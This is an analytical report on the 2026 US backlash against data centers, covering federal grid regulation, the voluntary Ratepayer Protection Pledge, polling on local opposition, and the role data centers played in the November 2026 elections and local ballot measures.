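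FERC did this through "show cause" orders, which require each operator to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. The law firm Willkie (2026) compares the approach with earlier FERC proceedings that produced workable terms for each company while limiting lawsuits. The orders gave operators detailed guidance, including on protecting ratepayers. According to another law firm, Linklaters, they covered five kinds of reform in six grid regions, with responses due by August 17. FERC left utilities outside those regions, including most in the Southeast, for possible action later.

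FERC had already addressed part of the problem in PJM. Some developers want to put a data center beside a power plant and connect it on the plant's side of the grid connection. If the plant already supplies the grid, this can leave less power for everyone else. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for these arrangements did not set out rates and terms clearly enough, and ordered changes. It addressed objections to that decision on the same day as the June orders, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

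PJM also proposed a faster track for connecting new power plants. It would accept up to ten projects a year for two years, each of at least 250 megawatts. This could help with supply, which the pledge can't fix by itself because a company willing to pay for a power plant may still wait years to connect it.

The White House had tried a more forceful approach in January, agreeing on principles with the governors of PJM's states. The EPA (2026) describes the plan as more than $15 billion of new power plants, which data centers would pay for whether or not they used the electricity. If PJM wrote that into its rules, it would be much closer to a guarantee than the pledge is. But in July, a White House spokeswoman complained that PJM had failed to carry out the principles.

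Even a good set of federal rules would leave the states to divide each utility's costs between data centers and households.

### Portsmouth and other industrial land

Kaptur wanted developers to use industrial sites that already had power lines. The project at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in southern Ohio, is much bigger than the reuse of an old factory. The plans involve a $33 billion partnership and 10 gigawatts of generation, including a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant. By comparison, the Grand Coulee Dam, the country's largest power station, has a capacity of about 6.8 gigawatts.

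Building there would spare farmland and could fit the promise of new supply, since the plan includes a gas plant as well as a data center. So little new supply cleared PJM's latest auction that the plant's 9.2 gigawatts would be an enormous addition, but the data center might use nearly all of it. If the data center opened before the plant, it would compete with other customers for power that is already scarce.

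At full power, an efficient gas plant of that size would burn around 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or about 1.5 percent of all the gas the country uses. That could raise costs for other gas users, and the pledge doesn't cover those costs. Choosing an industrial site also doesn't reduce air pollution, which is one of the worries about the gas-powered project in Tucker County.

Wright could not yet point to a finished project when he cited Portsmouth in April, because the department had announced the plan only "a little while ago", according to the memo. Ratepayers also can't tell from the partnership's $33 billion price what they would owe. The important terms for them are who pays for any new transmission lines and who bears the loss if the data center uses less power than planned.

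Other federal help with industrial land has been modest. The EPA published advice on reusing contaminated sites and an online map to help communities and developers assess them. These tools make sites easier to find, but developers still have to clean them up and connect them to power, so they may prefer to build on farmland.

### What the governors signed in July

On July 23, Trump presented an expanded pledge at the EPA's headquarters. The July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains the same five promises as the March version. It also has a new addendum, signed by 23 governors, including Ohio's Mike DeWine and Texas's Greg Abbott, who promise to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions".

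All 23 governors on the list are Republicans. Spokespeople for two Democratic governors who had worked on the January agreement, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, said neither had been invited, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. Only four of the 13 states in PJM have a governor on the list: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The governor of Virginia, which has a huge concentration of data centers, is not on it.

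Fifty-five utilities, 106 electric cooperatives and 28 data center developers also joined the pledge. Its promises still describe what data center companies will do, so it is unclear what a utility commits to by signing. Some utilities treated the pledge as a description of their existing policy. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), the head of PPL pointed to his company's "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs", which the pledge lacks.

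The White House said the pledge now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure is the share of electricity that the signers deliver, and it doesn't mean that 80 percent of customers have an enforceable guarantee.

Jeff Dennis, who runs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that having utilities on board made a "meaningful difference" because utilities and governors can push the institutions with real authority to act. He thought the promise of new supply would be the hardest to keep, since utilities disagree about whether their customers should be able to buy power for themselves.

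That week, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Castor and the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans. Boak and Daly (2026) wrote in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* that the bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades. The States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026) describes a weaker bill that would only require state regulators to consider adopting such standards, so a state could still decline. The Data Center Coalition had supported an earlier draft that also covered other large power users, but objected when the committee narrowed it to data centers.

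### Promises to states, and evidence of compliance

Some companies have made separate commitments to states. In June, Amazon wrote to Abbott that data centers should pay the full cost of their own energy infrastructure. The letter also covered water, which the pledge omits. Amazon repeated its goal of returning more water to communities than it uses by 2030, and said that in 2025 its data centers had returned three gallons for every four they used. It also supported reporting that would let Texans check at least some of its claims by showing how much water is used and how much of it comes from sources unfit for drinking.

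Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the consumer group the Utility Reform Network, told Boak and Daly that companies signing the pledge were also opposing a California bill to "force them to deliver on their promises". Florida adopted a law on data centers' energy costs in May. Governor Ron DeSantis, who did not sign the pledge, said it would stop utilities from passing those costs on to households and small businesses.

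The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists seven projects and agreements, which are the administration's best evidence that the pledge is working.

| State | Companies | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | DTE Energy, Google, Oracle | Billions in projected customer savings |
| Indiana | NiSource, Amazon, Alphabet | At least $1.4 billion returned to customers over 15 years |
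| Georgia | Southern Company | Base rates frozen through 2029; over $100 a year saved by a typical household |
| Mississippi | Entergy, Amazon | About $2 billion in customer benefits |
| Wisconsin | Alliant Energy, QTS and other developers | Developers pay all their energy and infrastructure costs; five-year rate freeze |
| Louisiana | Entergy, Meta | Meta pays the full cost of connecting its data center |
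| Texas | Crusoe | A 900-megawatt campus runs entirely on its own gas power and batteries |

These agreements could be very good for customers, and several go beyond protecting them from higher bills. But the White House doesn't date them, so its list can't show that the pledge led to any of them. Most of the savings are forecasts that depend on how much power the data centers use and what the utilities would have charged without them. In Louisiana, the claim covers only the cost of connecting the data center, a much narrower promise than paying for the power plants that supply it.

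None of the seven examples is in PJM's market, where the evidence that data centers have raised household bills is strongest. The pledge also doesn't require companies to report anything, so outsiders have no standard way to check whether each new data center came with new supply.

In August, Microsoft, one of the original signers, told FERC that service agreements for data centers it plans in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers, according to Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in those contracts, but if it is right, a company that wants to keep its promise may still need a regulator to change the terms.

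## The administration's effort to win over the public, May to October 2026

On June 30, at a Washington summit held by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, Wright explained how he thought the public perception of AI could change. He had told Kaptur two and a half months earlier that it had to. He said that people who fought data centers had "heard one side of the story" and that there was "nothing wrong with them", and he asked the audience of technology experts and executives to respect their concerns. Short, honest conversations were "how you change hearts and minds", he said, and a grassroots information campaign would eventually "roll over the opposition", according to Combs, in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*.

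This was friendlier than talk of marketing, but Wright still assumed that opponents lacked information and would change their minds once they had it. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, had argued much the same earlier that month in Chalfant (2026), *Nvidia exec touts ‘significant’ data center benefits*. He thought the benefits clearly outweighed the harms and that the industry had "a big mountain to climb" in helping people understand this. He also said that other factors affected electricity bills far more than data centers did.

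Better information doesn't always help the industry. An Ohio resident who read the PJM market monitor's reports would learn that data centers were not the main cause of high bills but had added billions of dollars to the cost of capacity.

### What others on Wright's side were saying

Earlier in June, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the White House and the FBI to investigate whether China was behind some of the opposition. "Americans deserve to know who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign," he said. E&E News reported that two counties in his district had already passed one-year moratoriums, and that a third had voted down a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition. Maranda McDaniel, who started a similar petition in Daviess County, said she was "really surprised" by how quickly it took off.

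The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, did not fully back Guthrie. Its head, Josh Levi, accepted that some of the opposition was organic. Guthrie said he did not minimize people's concerns.

Power the Future, an advocacy group, blamed American environmental organizations instead. Such organizations may well help residents write petitions and find lawyers, but the objections would still be the residents' own. Power the Future made a better argument when it said that data centers bring Loudoun County, Virginia, $890 million a year in local tax revenue and save the average homeowner $3,000.

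President Trump's remarks became harsher over the summer. When he presented the expanded Ratepayer Protection Pledge on July 23, he told technology companies to convince communities "how great these things are", and added, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." Raw Story's headline, *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints* (2026), presents this as advice to communities, although the article says he was addressing the companies. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, because the jobs and taxes were "enormous". *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reported that he also thought data centers needed "a little public relations help".

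At the end of August he accused opponents of wanting "to end up being backwards and poor". On September 14, in a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played to a conference audience, Trump said, "It's a hoax." He then posted that Democrats were perpetrating an "AI Hoax" and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam". Heatmap News' *Trump's New Data Center Defense* (2026) presents Trump's remarks as a defense of data centers, but those it quotes address fear of AI itself rather than complaints about wells or power bills. For example, Trump told Huang, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

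Wright had told the industry that opponents were reasonable people who deserved to be heard. By mid-September, the news had also carried claims that opponents might be victims of Chinese disinformation, that they wanted to be poor, and that Democrats had invented the problem.

### Republican unease

Republicans running for office were more cautious. On August 18, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, warned in a memo that data centers could cost Senator Jon Husted of Ohio his seat. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, was calling Husted the "face of data centers in Ohio" in ads. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and predicted that if he lost because of them, politicians across the country would avoid the next project.

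This was close to Wright's April warning but explained more clearly how opposition could slow construction. A frightened governor or senator can change tax law and permitting for a whole state, which no township board can do. The committee also wanted more than better communication, and suggested that voters might prefer a Republican who would allow a data center only if the community voted for it and the project paid for its own power and water.

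Texas Governor Greg Abbott celebrated a $40 billion Google investment in November 2025. After his Democratic challenger attacked him over data centers, he promised to end their sales tax exemption and hold up projects for review. Trump said of the change, "I think it's a mistake." In Nevada, the Democratic candidate for governor quickly used Trump's praise of data centers against the Republican incumbent. James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, told Bedayn and colleagues that the White House appeared "tone deaf" at best.

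### How opinion moved

Gallup had reported by May, before most of this happened, that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center near their homes. The best evidence of change since the winter comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which repeated a question from its February–March survey. The share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, and the share in favor fell from 21 to 14 percent. Forty-four percent were strongly opposed. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed them, and adults under 30 had the highest opposition of any age group, at 70 percent.

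Other pollsters found local opposition of between 44 and about 75 percent. *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence". A poll by Yale's climate communication program, summarized by Rewiring America (2026), also found that 60 percent of registered voters expected a nearby data center to raise their bills. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found the least opposition, at 44 percent.

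| Poll, 2026 | Date | Sample | Favor one locally | Oppose one locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, in Rewiring America | Released June 9 | Registered voters | Not reported | 58% |
| UVA National Security Institute | June | More than 3,200 adults | Under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% |
| America Is All In | July | Americans | 35% | 44% |
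| Heatmap Pro, in Heatmap News | August | Americans | Not reported | About 75% |

These polls used different questions, so the table can't show a trend from June to August. Support depended on location in the America Is All In poll, where respondents favored data centers in general by nine points but opposed one in their own community by the same margin.

By the end of the summer, people were also more likely to say new data centers were bad for the country than good for it, by 51 percent to 20 percent in the *Economist*/YouGov poll of August 28 to 31. Pew found that views of data centers had become more negative since January, but many people were still unsure about them or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

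Public support was declining well before the administration's efforts began, so none of this proves that they backfired. Support among voters for building data centers across the country fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to 36 percent in April 2026, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Annenberg began its summer interviews two weeks before Wright spoke at the Amazon summit, so its results are weak evidence of the speech's effect. They give more reason to doubt that the pledge helped, because opposition rose by 12 points in the months after the companies signed it in early March.

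Public views of AI hardly changed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 42 percent in the spring, a difference too small to be meaningful. The interviews ended on July 19, before the September resignations and safety warnings at AI companies. Wright had set out to improve the image of AI, but up to July the public had turned against data centers much faster than against AI itself.

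### Whether facts change minds

The best case for Wright's theory comes from *Data Centers: Voters Are Persuadable, But They Want Accountability and Clean Energy* (2026), a report by the Rainey Center, a think tank, on an online survey of 1,010 registered voters from May 15 to 18. In a question about water, pollsters told voters that a data center's cooling system can often run for as long as a decade on a single fill, then asked whether this made them more or less supportive of data centers. Thirty-seven percent said more and 6 percent said less.

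| What voters heard | More supportive minus less supportive |
|---|---|
| The project would bring major upgrades to the local grid | +33 points |
| Data centers recycle water | +31 points |
| Companies often invest in local infrastructure, charities and jobs | +28 points |
| Companies must build their own power supply | +22 points |

The Rainey Center concluded that opposition rests on "misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts," but its survey can't support a conclusion that strong. Someone who moves from strongly opposed to mildly opposed counts as more supportive, so a 31-point difference does not mean that support rose by 31 points. Most voters said the water information made no difference or weren't sure. The survey had no comparison group that went without the information, and people tend to give a pollster the answer that a question invites.

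Some of the "facts" in the survey were also doubtful. Its most successful argument, at +37, was that there had been "a lot of lies" and that new data centers "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid". Some do, but most of the data centers in PJM's forecasts will draw on the grid, which is why they raise capacity prices. The survey also described the pledge as "requiring" companies to build power plants, though the pledge is voluntary. A campaign that used these claims could win support at first but lose it once residents checked them.

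StrategyCorp, a Canadian consultancy, got a different result on water. Its *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026) advises companies to promise action before explaining anything, because on water "context never works". Fifty-seven percent of its respondents were concerned about water.

Rainey's pollsters tried three factual replies to the belief that AI will destroy jobs, including that unemployment had stayed at around 4 percent. These also had little effect, and by the end of the questions the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 57 to 59 percent.

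Using AI doesn't seem to reduce opposition to data centers much either. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users, but 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users opposed local data centers. Zhang and Siddiki found in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that northern Virginians who have lived near data centers for many years also resist new ones.

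Wright was right that few people knew about the pledge. Only 9 percent of the voters in Rainey's survey had heard that companies had signed it. But when the pollsters explained that it had no legal enforcement, just 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it law. Telling people about the pledge could help, but they become more likely to ask for something stronger as they learn more about it.

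### National benefits and local ones

The University of Virginia institute ran an experiment to find out why people object. It randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Warehouses were the most popular and landfills the least. Cole (2026) reports in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* that data centers met more opposition than nuclear plants.

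The institute also asked how much the facility would benefit the respondents, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. People expected data centers to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. But data centers ranked last for benefits to the town, and expected local benefits explained much of the difference in whether people would accept a facility. One in three people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably, compared with only 15 percent of those who considered a data center, and a fifth of that 15 percent were skeptical.

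Many people already accept that data centers are good for the country but doubt that their own town will gain, which is a serious problem for arguments about curing cancer or beating China. Voters in the Rainey survey ranked beating China in AI last among seven priorities for data centers. When asked to choose, 48 percent wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies then built more data centers overseas, while 28 percent wanted to make it easier to build in the United States. The gap had doubled since February.

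Researchers in Germany, using a better method, similarly found that a project's terms mattered more than a general reminder of why the country might need it. Prompting some people to think about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing, raised support for data centers only slightly. The researchers also asked people to judge imaginary projects whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Electricity prices, the energy source and the operator's nationality all changed people's answers considerably, according to *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*. People much preferred German or European firms to American or Chinese ones.

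Cole's article goes further and argues that people who reject data centers are really objecting to AI. *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes Maura Austin, a researcher at the institute, as saying that people were "channeling that resistance into data centers". In *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (ITIF, 2026), a pollster for the technology think tank ITIF drew the same conclusion from a survey of 2,007 adults on August 8 to 12.

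Resentment of AI probably plays some part, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. The four facilities differ in many ways besides their connection to AI, and each group had only about 200 people. Expecting few jobs from a data center is a judgment about data centers rather than AI, and it is usually correct. If opposition were mainly about AI, it should also have been much lower among the heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey, who feel better about the technology, but it was not.

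### What money could buy

Promises about costs did better than general arguments. GoodPower, a group that favors clean energy, and the polling firm Data for Progress showed people hypothetical project designs. The results came out in October. Protecting electricity rates was effective at gaining support, while replacing gas with solar power did less, according to Heatmap News' *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers* (2026). That finding is more believable because GoodPower presumably wanted solar to do better.

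StrategyCorp's respondents had similar priorities. A promise to cover any increase in household electricity bills was convincing to 49 percent, the same share as for grants to schools, food banks and libraries. A promise to buy renewable energy was convincing to 41 percent.

Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that, in another October poll, commitments to pay electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage weakened support for statewide moratoriums. Fernandez (2026) reported in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* that three-quarters of people in a September survey said they would be more supportive if developers offset costs instead of raising them.

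In its June survey, the University of Virginia institute asked the 2,642 people who did not already favor a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would make them say they supported one. The median answer was $10,000. Richer people wanted more, and the median among those earning over $150,000 was $50,000.

The institute estimated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 1.5 percent of the cost of the $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan. If people acted as they said they would, the payments would win over about half of the non-supporters and bring total support to nearly 60 percent. But 22 percent of non-supporters would not accept a data center even for $1 million each. They make up about 18 percent of all adults, roughly the same share as supported a data center without being paid.

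People aren't bound by the price they name in a survey, and some may have been bargaining. Still, the answers suggest that many opponents object more to the terms they're offered than to data centers themselves. Heatmap News' *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* (2026) also points to money, since tax revenue was the leading reason for support in its October poll.

However, a Harvard and MIT poll published in April found that people cared more about how a data center would change their community than about electricity prices. At the time, 40 percent still supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed one. The summary in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests that even a perfect guarantee on bills would not address what worries many people most.

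### Local control and trust

Local control was popular in polls. In the Rainey survey, 48 percent wanted the community to have the main say through a public vote, and only 9 percent wanted the federal government to decide. Two-thirds supported making developers sign agreements on local hiring, infrastructure and payments before they build. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters conducted July 17 to 19, 42 percent thought data centers brought benefits but needed stronger rules, 29 percent wanted communities to limit them, and 14 percent wanted communities to support their construction.

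These polls show that people want a say, but not that having one would make them more favorable. A public vote might make residents trust the process and still end in a refusal, as in Saline. Researchers have tested the effect of money much more directly, and on the evidence so far, financial guarantees shifted opinion most reliably. Facts about water may have helped a little. Local control looks more like a condition that people set before they will consider an offer.

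How people respond to an offer also depends on who makes it. On June 30, the head of a federal agency asked an industry audience to go out and change minds. The University of Virginia institute asked people whether the companies behind each facility would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead, and data center developers were rated worst. The research firm Escalent asked Americans which sources give credible information about data centers. Community and environmental organizations and independent energy experts scored highest, at 30 percent each, while data center companies and federal agencies tied for last, at 15 percent.

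Adhum Carter Wolde-Lule, a director of Prism Power, argued in December that the industry's problem was credibility, not communication. "The honest offer is money," Wolde-Lule wrote in *America's data center industry doesn't have a communications problem* (2026).

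## The November 2026 elections and what followed

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Many of the winners had promised to restrain data centers, and several of these states are among the busiest for data center construction. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact figures in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one.

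Data Center Watch then checked the winners' positions. Of the 34 winners in governor's races that the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. The first number matters less than it seems to, because "stronger regulation" can mean anything from publishing a data center's water use to capping its size, and by autumn hardly any candidate opposed it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes Trump as "perhaps the only national politician to say positive things about data centers".

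In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium. Under pressure from his Republican opponent, he came to support one and ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and he won. Voters who disliked data centers had no obvious party to vote against.

### Ohio and Texas

Kaptur kept her seat in a race called at 2:53 the morning after the election, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Marcy Kaptur wins reelection to U.S. House in Ohio's 9th Congressional* (2026). Ohio had redrawn her district in October 2025 to lean more Republican, according to CBS News' *Democratic Rep. Marcy Kaptur wins rematch in Ohio's 9th District* (2026), and her opponent, Derek Merrin, had nearly beaten her in 2024. The signs she had described to Wright may have reflected votes for her, but Democrats did well all over Ohio, so her win is weak evidence of how voters felt about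 data centers.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, who had attacked Senator Jon Husted over data centers, beat him by about five points. Another Democrat, Amy Acton, won the governorship. A Bowling Green State University poll the month before found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, although he had also turned against data centers. When Trump called that turn a mistake in August, Abbott's press secretary replied that "unprecedented" growth in demand could endanger the state's power grid (Webb, 2026, *Trump calls Texas’ data center crackdown a ‘mistake’*). Democrat James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost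 about $3.3 billion.

The clearest rural case is the race for Texas agriculture commissioner. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the job since 1986, said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory. He told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere worried about their dwindling water supplies. Matthew Rodriguez, who helped found a community group in El Paso, gave a different reason in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. He said rural Texans saw the people who were closing their schools for lack of money give billions to data centers.

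Both explanations are plausible, but Tucker is explaining his own win. Texas Democrats also won the governorship, the Senate seat and the state House that day, so he might well have won without mentioning data centers. A better test would be whether he ran ahead of Hinojosa and Talarico in the ranching counties.

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) makes a similar case for New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where a Democrat won unexpectedly. The New York Times credited the party's message on data centers with flipping four seats in Pennsylvania's state senate, according to a press roundup in The Week. Data centers are more likely to have decided races like these than a statewide one, because a few hundred angry households can swing a close local contest.

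### What happened when voters were asked directly

Alex Lundry, a pollster who built a results tracker for the election, counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of the 47 and took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes, as Lundry (2026) reported in *Data Center Doldrums*. Ballotpedia's count is lower, as Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Most of the difference seems to be in Maine, where Lundry found seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia three.

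| Type of measure (Lundry) | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General rule on zoning or development | 5 | 51% |
| Bond requirement for developers who want tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

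Some of these places are very rural. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned 546 acres of countryside for data centers in February. The data center deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning. In Morgan County, Illinois, more than 10,000 people voted, and 88 percent supported restrictions. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected their village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. But in Alhambra, a city of 80,000 outside Los Angeles, 83 percent also voted to lock in the city's ban.

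The campaign group Conserve Ohio backed changes to the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Reports on the Ohio results mention no vote on the group's proposed constitutional amendment, which suggests the amendment did not reach the ballot. Several towns adopted its 25-megawatt limit locally, including Oregon, a suburb of Kaptur's home city of Toledo.

The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The wording did not mention data centers. Measures that did averaged 76 percent for restriction, compared with 64 percent for the rest. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting zoning, which many rural voters also dislike. The zoning measure passed with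 just 53 percent.

Measures that set up a review or a public vote on data centers did worse than measures that banned them. This weakens the Washington Post's argument after the elections that voters had not rejected data centers and were "demanding better terms", because if most voters had wanted better terms, the bans should have done worse. The Post pointed to measures that sought financial guarantees or temporary pauses. The 87 percent vote in Perry, Ohio, for making developers post a bond supports its argument, but Perry's was the only measure on financial guarantees in Ballotpedia's list, which also has 17 full or partial bans.

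These results do not measure national opinion. Residents often had to collect signatures to get a question on the ballot, so the votes took place mostly where people were already organized. Exit polls are a better measure. NBC and CBS both reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, though the networks have usually shared one exit poll, so both figures may come from the same interviews. In the CBS figures, 62 percent of Republicans were opposed, as were majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas.

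### Whether data centers changed votes

According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican, choosing candidates for other reasons. The share of people who say the issue affects their vote depends heavily on how pollsters word the question.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
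| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote | 33% |
| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

The two middle rows from TrueDot come from an experiment within a survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October. TrueDot split the sample at random. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes got the follow-up question. Giving people an easy way to say "no" cut the share by 24 points. OpenAI, which paid for the survey, had an interest in a low number, but that doesn't explain a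 gap between two random halves of the same sample.

NBC's 56 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many votes the issue affected. The issue also ranked well below other concerns in the same exit poll, where 90 percent named government corruption, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Still, in NBC's October poll, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue. Data centers had not been on the list in March.

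Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election" and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. The Associated Press likewise reported that data centers weren't among most voters' top issues and that the subject often merged with the cost of living. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, also linked the two. People also had concerns besides electricity bills. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher bills as their main worry about data centers, 15 percent harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water. In an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, 28 percent of respondents raised environmental damage in their own words and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life.

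Those researchers argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the backlash and the Democratic sweep are related. In their survey, 65 percent of adults opposed a local data center, but the survey took place before the election, so it can't show whether that opposition affected how people voted. A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), but voters can prefer a party on an issue that doesn't decide their vote.

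#### Counties with and without data centers

The most direct evidence comes from Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, which compared election returns in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Counties with large data centers swung 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state, and the pattern appeared in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator it examined.

Data centers tend to be built in certain kinds of counties, so some of that gap could have other causes. The group therefore looked separately at deep-red counties, which Trump had won by at least 20 points. In those with a proposed but unbuilt data center, the extra swing was 1.1 points after adjusting for past votes, population, race and how rural the county was. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that the memo calls this an association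 and not proof.

In deep-red counties that already had a large data center, the number of Republican votes fell by an extra 1.1 percent, while the number of Democratic votes did not change significantly. This looks more like Republicans staying home than switching sides. In a county that votes 70 to 30 for Republicans, losing 1.1 percent of the Republican vote narrows the margin by only about half a point, compared with the raw gap of 2.1 points in those counties. Other differences between the counties probably explain much of the raw gap.

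Husted lost the state by five points, so an effect of one or two points in some counties could not have caused his defeat. But Humans First's comparison can miss part of the effect, because customers in PJM's region pay capacity costs even in counties without data centers. If higher bills turned voters against Republicans throughout Ohio, that swing would appear in both groups of counties and cancel out when Humans First subtracted one from the other.

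#### Advertising and money

Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason explains this by noting that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. A simpler possible explanation is that campaigns buy most of their ads in close races, and a Democrat in a close race will usually do worse than one in a safe seat, whatever the ads are about. Before the election, operatives from both parties had told the New York Post that the data center message was performing poorly.

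The AI industry's political spending achieved little. Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and an affiliate, Build American AI, spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock found "little to show for it", and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into wins. Many other well-funded campaigns also lost in such a lopsided year.

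#### Other explanations

The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. In 2026, the war in Iran had also raised gasoline prices, and groceries, housing and health care were expensive. Garofalo (2026) writes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that all of this made a Democratic victory predictable, but that few people predicted one so large. Democrats won Senate seats in South Carolina, Iowa and Texas. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had no net gain in any chamber.

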